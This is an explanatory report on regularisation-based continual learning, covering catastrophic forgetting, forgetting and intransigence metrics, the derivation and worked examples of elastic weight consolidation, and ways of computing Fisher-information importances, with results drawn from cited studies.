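# Regularisation-based continual learning: keeping earlier knowledge when a neural network is retrained

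## Why networks forget when they are retrained

Regularisation-based continual learning is a family of methods for training a neural network on new data while keeping what it learned from older data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. If someone later trains the same network on different examples, its performance on the original ones tends to drop quickly and by a large amount, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Regularisation-based methods counter this by adding to the new training objective a penalty that grows as the network departs from its earlier version, called the anchor.

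A trained network may need updating because relevant data turn up after an expensive training run, because someone wants to correct its errors or bias, or because a device in the field has to learn in real time. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) gives these examples and describes continual learning as learning step by step from a stream of data whose distribution changes.

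### Two rounds of training on one set of weights

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the examples. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $L(\theta)$ for the loss. One can picture a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Gradient descent computes the slope at the current position, usually from a small batch of examples, and takes a short step downhill:

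$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

In a second round of training on new data, $L_{\text{new}}$ takes the place of $L_{\text{old}}$. The weights start at a low point of the old landscape and move downhill on a different one. The old loss appears nowhere in the update, so nothing in the procedure reacts if it climbs. To a first approximation, one step on the new data changes the loss on any old example by

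$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

so an old example suffers when its gradient points against the gradient of the new data. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports a test of this in language models. The experimenters trained models on questions they had answered wrongly and watched the questions they had answered correctly. Among the correct ones whose gradients opposed the new data, forgetting fell mostly on the third with the strongest opposition.

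An example with two weights shows the problem. Let the old loss be $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, and suppose the first round of training ended at $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 1$, where that loss is zero. Let the new loss be $(w_1 - 3)^2$. Gradient descent on the new loss moves $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because the new loss doesn't depend on $w_2$. The new loss is now zero, but the old loss has risen to 4. Training on both losses together would reach $w_1 = 3$, $w_2 = -1$, where both are zero.

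As van de Ven and colleagues point out, a real network that forgets the first of two tasks when trained on one after the other can learn both from mixed examples. A lack of capacity therefore does not explain the forgetting.

### The first demonstrations, and what exactly disappears

Early researchers expected only mild interference. Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a network 17 sums that involve adding one, then 17 that involve adding two. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the second, to 1% after five more, and to none by the fifteenth. By contrast, people who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one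 forget the first list gradually. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks built to model human recognition memory, and none of the variants he tried solved the problem.

French attributed forgetting to the network's use of a single set of weights for every input. Sharing weights lets the network generalise from one example to another, but it also means that a change made for one input can disturb its responses to others. He described "weight cliffs", regions where even a small change to the weights wrecks earlier learning.

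A low score on an earlier task does not always mean that the knowledge is gone. Hetherington and Seidenberg noticed early on that some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could relearn it very quickly. Later work found that networks cannot always relearn this quickly.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on two sets of invented biographies, then continued training on new people only, choosing the new facts to overlap with just one of the old sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered although those biographies never reappeared, and then declined slowly without recovering again. They argue that the early updates push the internal representations of all the old facts in one common direction, which hides the facts while leaving their relative positions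 almost intact. Normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals, cause this shift to reverse once the network has learned the new facts. The slow decline comes from separate damage to each fact, which accumulates. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update brought old facts back.

Some large changes to a network during retraining are harmless in the long run, while some small ones do lasting damage. This complicates any method that works by limiting change. Accuracy measured at a single point in training also cannot show whether earlier knowledge has been erased or is only hidden.

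Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, locate much of the forgetting in language models in the output weights for tokens (words or pieces of words) that rarely or never appear in the new data. Adam, the standard method for updating weights, divides each step by the recent size of that weight's gradient plus a small constant. Raising this constant for the output layer alone removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven configurations that trained stably. Repairing the same weights after training recovered less than 5%, so they have to be protected during training.

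### Why not train on everything again

Mixing old and new examples would avoid most of this forgetting, but Van de Ven and colleagues note that continuing to train an existing network on both often gives unsatisfactory results. Practitioners therefore tend to retrain from scratch on all the data at regular intervals, which takes a great deal of computation. For the largest models, almost no one except the developers can do this. The 2026 essay *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* gives this as a main reason for the renewed interest in the field.

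Besides cost, storage limits and privacy concerns can prevent the reuse of earlier data, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) notes. Someone who downloads a language model and adapts it to a new language usually receives the weights but not the text they were trained on. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats this lack of access as the root cause of forgetting. The goal is a low loss summed over all tasks so far, and that sum can't be computed without the old data.

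### Stability, plasticity and three settings

Stability is how well a network keeps old abilities during further training, and plasticity is how well it acquires new ones. Freezing every weight gives perfect stability and no plasticity, while ordinary further training gives high plasticity but little stability. Most methods improve one by giving up some of the other, a tension researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma.

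How hard the problem is depends heavily on what the network must do at test time. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish three settings, all of which can be illustrated with a standard exercise called Split MNIST. MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits. The exercise divides the ten digits into five pairs, such as 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and the network trains on one pair after another. Suppose the network has trained on all five pairs and is then given an image of a 7.

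| Setting | What the network must answer | Accuracy after training on the pairs in turn | Accuracy after training on all pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | This image comes from the pair 6 and 7: which is it? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is this digit even or odd? (The pair is unknown.) | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

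Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias measured these accuracies without any protection against forgetting and averaged them over 20 runs. Guessing would give 50% in the first two settings and 10% in the third. The 19.9% is almost exactly what a network would score if it recognised the last pair of digits and got every earlier digit wrong.

In task-incremental learning, the network knows which task it faces, so one could avoid forgetting altogether by training a separate small network for each task. The interesting question is whether sharing weights works better. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same but the inputs change, as when a driving system trained in summer encounters snow. Class-incremental learning is harder because the network must also distinguish between classes it learned at different times. A network can learn to tell 0 from 1 and then 2 from 3, forget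 nothing, and still never have been trained to tell 1 from 2.

Split MNIST also switches abruptly from one pair of digits to the next. Real data often drift gradually, which makes many penalties harder to apply because they need a definite moment at which to store the anchor.

### Measuring what a network has kept

Average accuracy alone doesn't show whether a network forgot an old task or failed to learn a new one. After training on two tasks in turn, a network that forgot the first and scores 0% on it and 100% on the second has the same average as one that scores 100% on the first and learned nothing of the second. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues therefore measure the two failures separately in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018). Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $k$ in order. The accuracies below are percentages invented for illustration.

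| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 92 | 88 | – |
| After training on task 3 | 71 | 79 | 93 |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row:

$$A_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(71 + 79 + 93) = 81$$

The forgetting of a task is its best earlier accuracy minus its current accuracy:

$$f_j = \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}$$

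Forgetting is $92 - 71 = 21$ points for task 1 and $88 - 79 = 9$ for task 2, an average of 15. Task 3 does not count because no task came after it. These figures use the best earlier score on each task, which includes a slight improvement on task 1 while the network trained on task 2. Wang and colleagues instead use the score immediately after training on each task, which gives drops of 19 and 9, an average of 14. The two conventions usually give similar results, but figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same one.

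Chaudhry and colleagues also measure intransigence, the failure to learn something new. They compare the network under test with a reference network that has access to all the data. Intransigence is the reference network's accuracy on the latest task minus the tested network's accuracy on it. In the invented example, if the reference network scored 96% on task 3, intransigence would be 3 percentage points.

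Joint training on all the data is the usual upper benchmark for a retrained network. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, show that forgetting and lost plasticity explain only part of the gap below it. They split image datasets at random into four similar chunks, trained a network on the chunks in turn, and saved a frozen copy after each, so that no learned feature could disappear. A simple classifier on top of all the copies still did worse than one on top of a single network that had trained at each stage on all the data so far. They attribute the rest of the gap to never seeing the data together. A set of frozen copies is an imperfect stand-in for one ideal network, though they checked this and found only a minor effect. A penalty could therefore prevent forgetting completely and still leave a network short of joint training.

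### The general form of a penalty

Remedies for forgetting fall into three families. Regularisation methods, the subject of this report, add a penalty to the new loss that keeps the network's weights or outputs close to what they were before retraining. Replay methods mix stored or generated examples of old data into the new training data. Architectural methods give each task its own parameters by masking parts of the network or adding new parts.

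A penalised loss has the form

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \, D(\theta, \theta^*)$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the weights of the anchor, $D$ measures how far the network has moved from it, and $\lambda$, the penalty strength, sets how heavily that distance counts. A weight penalty measures the distance between the weights themselves, typically as a sum of squared changes in which each weight has its own stiffness, or importance. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known example. An output penalty runs both networks on the same inputs and measures how far their predictions differ. A typical weight penalty needs only a copy of the old weights and one importance per weight, and no old examples, which is much of its appeal where the data are gone.

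We can see what $\lambda$ does in the toy case by starting again from $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and using the simplest distance, $(w_1 - 1)^2 + (w_2 - 1)^2$. With $\lambda = 1/3$, training settles at $w_1 = 2.5$, where the new loss is 0.25 and the old loss is 2.25. With $\lambda = 3$, it settles at $w_1 = 1.5$ and the two losses swap values. With $\lambda = 1$, both losses are 1. No value of $\lambda$ brings both to zero, because this distance penalises any movement of $w_2$, including the movement that would have kept the old loss at zero.

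A better distance measure removes the conflict. The old task depends only on the sum of the two weights, so a penalty of $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$ lets them move by equal amounts in opposite directions, and training then reaches $w_1 = 3$, $w_2 = -1$ for any positive $\lambda$. But this approach requires storing how each pair of weights jointly affects the old task, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of weights. A million weights would need a table of a trillion entries. Chaudhry and colleagues call storing this table practically infeasible. Like most designers of weight penalties, they keep one number per weight and treat the weights as independent.

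## Elastic weight consolidation step by step

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses probability theory to calculate how important each weight is. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced the method at the AI company DeepMind in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). DeepMind's *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks* compares the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, which is why the method is called elastic. EWC assumes that a good solution to the new task lies close to the old weights. This is plausible in a large network because many different settings of the weights perform a task equally well.

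### Bayes' rule with the old task as the prior

Call the old task A and the new one B, with data $D_A$ and $D_B$. Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights. The derivation of EWC works instead with a probability distribution over all possible settings. The prior is this distribution before seeing some data, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them, here in logarithms:

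$$\log p(\theta \mid D) = \log p(D \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta) - \log p(D)$$

The term $\log p(D \mid \theta)$ is the log of the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the data. Its negative is the usual training loss, summed over the examples. The last term doesn't involve the weights, so it doesn't affect which weights are most probable.

When the data arrive in two parts, the posterior after task A can serve as the prior for task B:

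$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B \mid D_A)$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B. Everything that task A's data imply about the weights is now in the second term. Someone who could store $p(\theta \mid D_A)$ exactly could delete the old data and still find the most probable weights given both tasks. (The original paper wrote the last term as $\log p(D_B)$. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, corrected this, but the term is constant and the method stays the same.)

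For a neural network, this posterior is a function of as many variables as there are weights, and it has no simple formula. It cannot be stored exactly, so EWC approximates it.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces a complicated distribution with a Gaussian (a bell curve, here in many dimensions) centred on its peak. Training on task A has already found a peak, the weights $\theta_A^*$. Near that point, $-\log p(\theta \mid D_A)$ can be expanded as a Taylor series. The first-order term vanishes because the slope at a peak is zero, which leaves

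$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_A^*)^\top H \,(\theta - \theta_A^*) + \text{constant}$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the function curves in each direction. A distribution whose negative logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian. Its mean is $\theta_A^*$ and its precision, the inverse of its variance, is $H$. Aich (2021), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, writes out this step in full. High precision means that task A's data allow a weight only a narrow range of values, while a weight with low precision can move a long way before the old task suffers.

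The approximation uses the curvature at a single point. Huszár notes that it becomes exact with unlimited data under certain conditions, but tends to make the distribution too narrow with finite data.

### The Fisher information as the precision

The Hessian is expensive to compute, and EWC uses the Fisher information in its place. For weight $i$, van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, defines it as

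$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_A^*}(y \mid x)}\left[ \left( \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\Big|_{\theta = \theta_A^*} \right)^2 \right] \right]$$

The Fisher information for weight $i$ is computed from the network trained on task A. For each input $x$ from that task, the network assigns a probability to each possible label $y$. The calculation squares the slope of each label's log probability with respect to weight $i$, then averages the squares over the labels, weighted by the network's own probabilities, and finally over the inputs.

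A squared slope can stand in for a curvature because probabilities always sum to one. Differentiating $\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = 1$ once shows that the average slope of $\log p$ is zero. Differentiating again gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial \theta_i^2}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right] = 0$$

so the average squared slope equals the average curvature of $-\log p$. These averages run over labels drawn from the network's own predictions, whereas the curvature of the training loss depends on the true labels. The two agree when the predictions match the data, and for this reason Huszár's derivation assumes near-perfect predictions on task A. With $N_A$ training examples, it then gives $H \approx N_A F$ plus a contribution from the original prior, which EWC ignores.

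The Fisher information also measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight. If weight $i$ alone changes by a small amount $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, which measures how much the two distributions differ, is about $\tfrac{1}{2} F_i \delta^2$. The penalty therefore estimates, from the weights alone, how far the predictions on task A's inputs have shifted.

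Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose the Fisher information because it needs only first derivatives, which training computes anyway, and because it is never negative. The true curvature can be negative if training stops short of a minimum, and a penalty built on it would then decrease as some weights moved away from the anchor.

### The diagonal and the final loss

The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, which is too large to store for a big network. EWC therefore keeps only the diagonal, the values $F_i$ above, and sets the rest to zero. Substituting the result into Bayes' rule, changing signs and dropping constants gives the loss for task B:

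$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2} F_i\, \delta_i^2, \qquad \delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*$$

Here $\delta_i$ is how far weight $i$ has moved from its anchor. The derivation has $N_A$, the number of examples in task A, in place of the penalty strength $\lambda$. Huszár explains that $\lambda$ replaced it to give more control over the approximation. Most software averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it, in which case the derivation implies $\lambda = N_A / N_B$, which is 1 when the two tasks have equally many examples.

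The procedure for two tasks is as follows.

1. Train the network on task A, ending at the weights $\theta_A^*$.
2. Save a copy of these weights as the anchor.
3. Run task A's examples through the trained network and compute $F_i$ for every weight.
4. Delete task A's data.
5. Continue training from $\theta_A^*$ on task B, changing each weight at every step by

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \frac{\partial L_B}{\partial \theta_i} - \eta \lambda F_i (\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*)$$

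For each weight, the method stores an anchor value and an importance in addition to the current value. According to Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018), in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, the extra computation is one forward pass to calculate the output and one backward pass to calculate the gradient per old example. Calculating the importances exactly takes more computation, since it needs a gradient for every possible label, and the faster estimates differ in quality. A third task raises the question of how to merge the importances and anchors of the first two.

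Maltoni and Lomonaco also point out that the last term of the update can be numerically unstable. If $\eta \lambda F_i$ exceeds 1, the step overshoots the anchor, and above 2 the penalty on its own moves the weight further from the anchor with each step. A few weights usually have much larger importances than the rest, so a $\lambda$ that suits most weights can still make training diverge. They capped the importances at a fixed maximum to prevent this.

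### A worked example with two weights

Let task A's loss be

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[100(w_1 - 1)^2 + (w_2 - 1)^2\right]$$

This is the loss of a model that predicts two numbers, $10 w_1$ and $w_2$, each with normally distributed error of variance 1, when the correct values are 10 and 1. The slope of the log-probability with respect to $w_1$ is ten times the first error, so its average square is $F_1 = 100$. The average square for $w_2$ is $F_2 = 1$. Training on task A ends at $(1, 1)$ with a loss of zero.

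Let task B's loss be $L_B = 5(w_1 + w_2 - 4)^2$, which is zero whenever the weights sum to 4 and equals 20 when training on B begins.

**Plain gradient descent.** The slope of $L_B$ is $10(w_1 + w_2 - 4)$ for both weights, so the weights move by equal amounts and stop at $(2, 2)$. At that point the loss on B is 0 and the loss on A is $\tfrac{1}{2}(100 + 1) = 50.5$.

**EWC with $\lambda = 1$.** Training minimises $L_B + \tfrac{1}{2}[100(w_1 - 1)^2 + (w_2 - 1)^2]$. Let $r = 4 - w_1 - w_2$ be the amount by which the weights still fall short of 4. At the minimum both slopes are zero:

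$$100(w_1 - 1) = 10r, \qquad (w_2 - 1) = 10r$$

Hence $w_1 - 1 = 0.1r$ and $w_2 - 1 = 10r$. Adding these gives $w_1 + w_2 - 2 = 10.1r$. By the definition of $r$, the left side is also $2 - r$, so $r = 2/11.1 \approx 0.180$. The weights end near $(1.018, 2.802)$, where

$$L_A \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left[100(0.018)^2 + (1.802)^2\right] \approx 1.64, \qquad L_B = 5r^2 \approx 0.16$$

**A uniform penalty.** If both weights have stiffness 50.5, the average of 100 and 1, each weight moves by $10r/50.5 \approx 0.198r$, so $2 - r = 0.396r$ and $r \approx 1.433$. Both weights end near 1.284.

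| Method | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | (2, 2) | 50.5 | 0 |
| Uniform penalty, stiffness 50.5 | (1.284, 1.284) | 4.06 | 10.26 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 1$ | (1.018, 2.802) | 1.64 | 0.16 |

The 14.33 in this table is the lowest total any uniform stiffness gives, whereas EWC's total is 1.80. EWC does better because it moves $w_2$ a hundred times as far as $w_1$.

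The example is an ideal case for EWC because task A's loss is exactly quadratic and its two weights don't interact. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is therefore identical to $L_A$, and EWC reaches the same weights as training on both losses together. In the earlier example, the old loss was $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, so the weights do interact and only their sum matters. The diagonal of the curvature matrix includes each weight's curvature, which is 2 for both, but not their interaction. EWC therefore becomes the uniform penalty that could not bring both losses to zero.

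### The 2017 experiments: shuffled digits

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST. Each task uses the same digit images but shuffles their pixels in its own fixed way, so the tasks are equally hard but need different solutions. When a network was trained on three of these tasks in turn without a penalty, its accuracy on the first fell as soon as training on the second began, and kept falling. A penalty applied equally to changes in every weight protected the first task much better but kept the network from learning the second well. With EWC, the network learned the later tasks and stayed accurate on the first.

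"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" also compares EWC, on a longer sequence of tasks, with dropout, which switches off random units during training. In earlier work, dropout had performed reasonably well on at most two pixel shufflings. With EWC, the average error grew only modestly as the number of tasks increased.

To check whether EWC assigns separate weights to each task, Kirkpatrick et al. also measured how much the Fisher information of two tasks overlapped. When the tasks differed only in a small central square of pixels, they relied on similar weights throughout the network. When nearly the whole image differed, the overlap shrank in the early layers but remained high near the output, where both tasks use the same ten digit labels.

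In a simpler test with an exact mathematical solution, a linear network learned random patterns one at a time. As the number of patterns neared the network's capacity, EWC retained more of them than plain gradient descent, but beyond capacity it retained fewer. Importances in EWC can only grow, so the weights become steadily harder to change. The networks in the other experiments did not show this failure, probably because they were far from capacity.

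### The 2017 experiments: ten Atari games

The second test used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. The program was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future score of each possible move. In each experiment it played ten Atari games in a random order, sometimes returning to a game it had left. Kirkpatrick and colleagues rescaled each game's score so that random play counted as 0 and human-level play as 1, capped it at 1, and added up the ten scores, for a maximum of 10.

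With plain gradient descent the total stayed below 1. With EWC the program learned to play several of the games, although its total was lower than ten separate networks, one per game, would have reached.

EWC was only one part of this system. A separate model of the screen images was used to infer which game was running, so that the program could apply the right penalties. Giving the program the true game label improved the score only modestly. Each unit also had a separate bias and multiplicative gain for each game. The program kept a short-term buffer of recent play for each game and trained on samples from it. The system therefore used some elements of architectural methods and replay, so the result does not show how well the penalty would work without them.

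According to the appendix of the 2016 preprint by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, the network had about four times as many parameters as the standard one. The penalty strength was 400, and the penalty protected a game only after 20 million frames of play.

### Do the importances pick out the right weights?

To find out why EWC fell short of separate networks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a program on a single game and then added random noise to its weights as it played. Uniform noise harmed performance more than noise shaped by the inverse of the Fisher information, which falls mostly on weights with low importance. The diagonal of the Fisher information therefore carries information about which weights matter.

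Kirkpatrick and colleagues then confined the noise to weight changes that, according to the Fisher information, should have no effect. This did as much damage as the noise shaped by the inverse Fisher, so some weights that EWC leaves free to move are important to the old task. They attribute this weakness to estimating the uncertainty of the weights from a single point, and call their Laplace approximation "crude".

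### A replication in 2025

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a replication that reuses the original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and added a version in which each task rotates the images by a different angle. EWC again forgot less than plain training and a uniform penalty, but learned some later tasks slightly less well. Over ten shufflings, however, it had a clear advantage only on the first task, because plain training forgot little in their setup. The benefit was larger on the rotated digits, both on the first task and overall.

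Their accuracy was lower than the original's. They list differences in tuning, architecture and computing power as possible causes, along with training tricks that the 2017 paper may have left out. A mismatch is unsurprising because, according to Van de Ven, the original paper did not explain in detail how it computed the Fisher information and had no official code.

The original protocol for the longer run stopped training on a task once the error on all tasks so far had risen for more than five checks in a row, then restored the weights to their best earlier state. When Loke and colleagues applied this rule in their replication, most tasks effectively received only two passes through the data, because forgetting of old tasks triggered the stop. They therefore also ran a version with ten passes per task.

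### What the penalty strength does

In the two-weight example the final losses have an exact formula for any positive $\lambda$:

$$L_A = \frac{202}{(\lambda + 10.1)^2}, \qquad L_B = \frac{20\lambda^2}{(\lambda + 10.1)^2}$$

| $\lambda$ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.94 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 4.95 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 16.50 |

Raising $\lambda$ always lowers the loss on A and raises the loss on B. Even a tiny $\lambda$ brings the loss on A below 2, compared with 50.5 for plain gradient descent. Many pairs of weights solve task B, and the penalty selects the pair that raises the loss on A least. With a very small $\lambda$, however, gradient descent takes a long time to reach that pair.

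In that example, the network had plenty of room to learn task B while keeping task A. In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, Ibrahim (2026) measured the trade-off when the two tasks conflict directly. Ibrahim trained a simulated electrical circuit of 40 nodes joined by adjustable resistors. Two nodes received input voltages, and the voltage at a third was the output. Task A required an output of 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and 0 for the inputs (0, 1), and task B required the reverse. Ibrahim compared a uniform penalty with one that weighted each resistor by its squared gradients on task A, with the weights scaled to an average of 1. The second penalty is close to EWC but does not use a full Fisher estimate. Forgetting is the rise in task A's loss, and the figures are averages over 20 random circuits.

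| Penalty | $\lambda$ | Forgetting | Final loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.257 | 0.192 |
| Uniform | 1 | 0.192 | 0.245 |
| Uniform | 5 | 0.074 | 0.386 |
| Uniform | 10 | 0.036 | 0.456 |
| Weighted | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.272 |
| Weighted | 1 | 0.036 | 0.458 |
| Weighted | 10 | 0.005 | 0.526 |

Each reduction in forgetting came with a higher loss on task B. At the strongest settings, the circuits had hardly learned task B. In a typical run, the loss on task B was about 0.51 before training on it began.

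The weighted penalty with $\lambda = 1$ and the uniform one with $\lambda = 10$ ended at almost the same point, so weighting by importance made the penalty stronger without improving the trade-off. Ibrahim also found that, without a penalty, the 10% of resistors that changed most accounted for 77% of all the change during training on B, and these tended to carry the most current for task A. This may explain the result, because importance weighting helps when the new task can use weights that the old task doesn't need, and here both tasks needed the same ones.

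Training length has a similar effect to $\lambda$. In the same circuits without any penalty, forgetting was 0.205 and the loss on B was 0.195 after 300 training steps per task, compared with 0.779 and 0.013 after 3,000 steps. A low forgetting score can therefore simply mean that the system has barely learned the new task.

This makes results with a large $\lambda$ easy to misread. *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning* (2026) describes networks that learned to recognise hand gestures from the muscle signals of one person after another. When $\lambda$ was too large, accuracy looked high only because the weights had stopped moving. A $\lambda$ tuned on six people did not carry over to all 27. Runs in which the weights kept moving still lost 16 to 29 percentage points to forgetting.

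The best $\lambda$ also depends on how the data are divided into tasks. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning* (2025), the models learned facts about how entities are related. When each task covered its own types of relation, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 cut forgetting from 10.4% to 6.9%, although final predictions were best at $\lambda = 1$. When the facts were divided among the tasks at random, the same increase raised forgetting from 2.9% to 5.1%. The exact value sometimes matters less. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026), a modified EWC performed best on an image benchmark with $\lambda$ between 10,000 and 20,000, and its performance declined only gradually beyond that range.

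Such values are far from the 1 that the derivation implies for tasks of equal size. In *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) take a best $\lambda$ further from 1 as a sign that the Gaussian approximates the true posterior less well. On a sequence of 50 shufflings of MNIST, the network with $\lambda = 1$ learned the latest task well but forgot the first, and $\lambda = 100$ had the opposite effect. A penalty that included interactions between weights in the same layer balanced the two tasks at $\lambda = 3$, but they found no value that did so for the diagonal penalty.

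A large $\lambda$ can be partly due to how the software computes the Fisher information, so it doesn't always mean the approximation is bad. Van de Ven found that a common shortcut for this computation needs a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation does, and advises against copying $\lambda$ from another paper.

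## How the importance of each weight is measured

The Fisher information is averaged over the old task's inputs and over the labels the network would predict for each input. Computing both averages in full is slow, so most implementations of EWC replace at least one of them with something faster to compute. Some of these shortcuts give almost no importance to the examples the network has learned best. Two other methods, Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses, do not use the Fisher information but measure something close to it.

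### Five ways to compute the Fisher information

Let $g_i(x, y)$ be the slope of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ with respect to weight $i$, measured at the end of training on an old task with $N$ examples. Van de Ven compares five ways to calculate the weight's importance.

| Version | Importance of weight $i$ |
|---|---|
| Exact | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, g_i(x,y)^2$ |
| Exact on a subset | the same, over $n$ randomly chosen examples |
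| Sampled labels | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_x g_i(x,\tilde y)^2$, with one label $\tilde y$ per input drawn from the network's predictions |
| Observed labels | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_x g_i(x,y_x)^2$, with the label $y_x$ from the dataset |
| Squared batch gradients | the average over batches of $\left(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{x \in \text{batch}} g_i(x,y_x)\right)^2$ |

The exact version needs more computation as the number of classes grows. Sampling one label per input gives the right answer on average but adds noise. Using the observed label gives a different quantity, usually called the empirical Fisher. Chaudhry and colleagues recommended it because a well-trained network's predictions should be close to the true labels, but researchers in optimisation have warned against it.

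Squaring the batch gradient probably became common because PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, returns only the combined gradient of a batch. Two popular continual learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, compute importance this way, and van de Ven thinks it is probably the most used version in the field. Averaging before squaring changes the result. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −3, the average of their squares is 9, but the square of their average is 0. For independent gradients that scatter around zero, the squared average over a batch of 128 is typically 128 times smaller than the average of the squares. A larger $\lambda$ can make up for a factor that all weights share, which may explain why this version needed such a large $\lambda$ in van de Ven's tests.

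Van de Ven tested the versions on Split CIFAR-10, a task-incremental benchmark like Split MNIST but with ten classes of small photographs instead of digits. The accuracies are averages over 30 runs, using the best $\lambda$ for each version.

| Version | Final accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 84.91% | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.57% | 668 |
| Sampled labels | 83.77% | 817 |
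| Observed labels | 83.28% | 817 |
| Squared batch gradients, batches of 128 | 83.38% | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.53% | 627 |

Every version scored at least about 14 points higher than training without a penalty. The exact calculation scored 1.6 points higher than the version using observed labels. The standard errors are about 0.7 points, so the ranking among the versions is much less certain than the benefit of a penalty. On the easier Split MNIST, all five versions reached about 99%, compared with 85.4% without a penalty, and differed mainly in which values of $\lambda$ worked.

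The exact calculation on 500 examples took no longer than the batch shortcut. Van de Ven therefore advises people with limited computing power to run the exact calculation on fewer examples.

### How many examples an estimate needs

Importance estimates can be very inaccurate when they use too few examples. Aryal (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?*, trained a small network on 20 pixel shufflings of MNIST in turn, estimating importance with sampled labels. Final accuracy was 61.7% when each task's estimate came from 10 examples and 83.2% when it came from 1,000. If the gradients are normally distributed, an estimate from $n$ examples has a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 45% for 10 examples and 10% for 200. The error is larger if extreme gradients are more common than in a normal distribution.

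Aryal also tried to reduce the noise with little extra compute by pulling each importance a quarter of the way towards the average of its group of weights. This added 19.6 points with 10 examples and 6.2 points with 50, but made almost no difference with 200 or more, because the noise was gone by then and the averaging only removed information.

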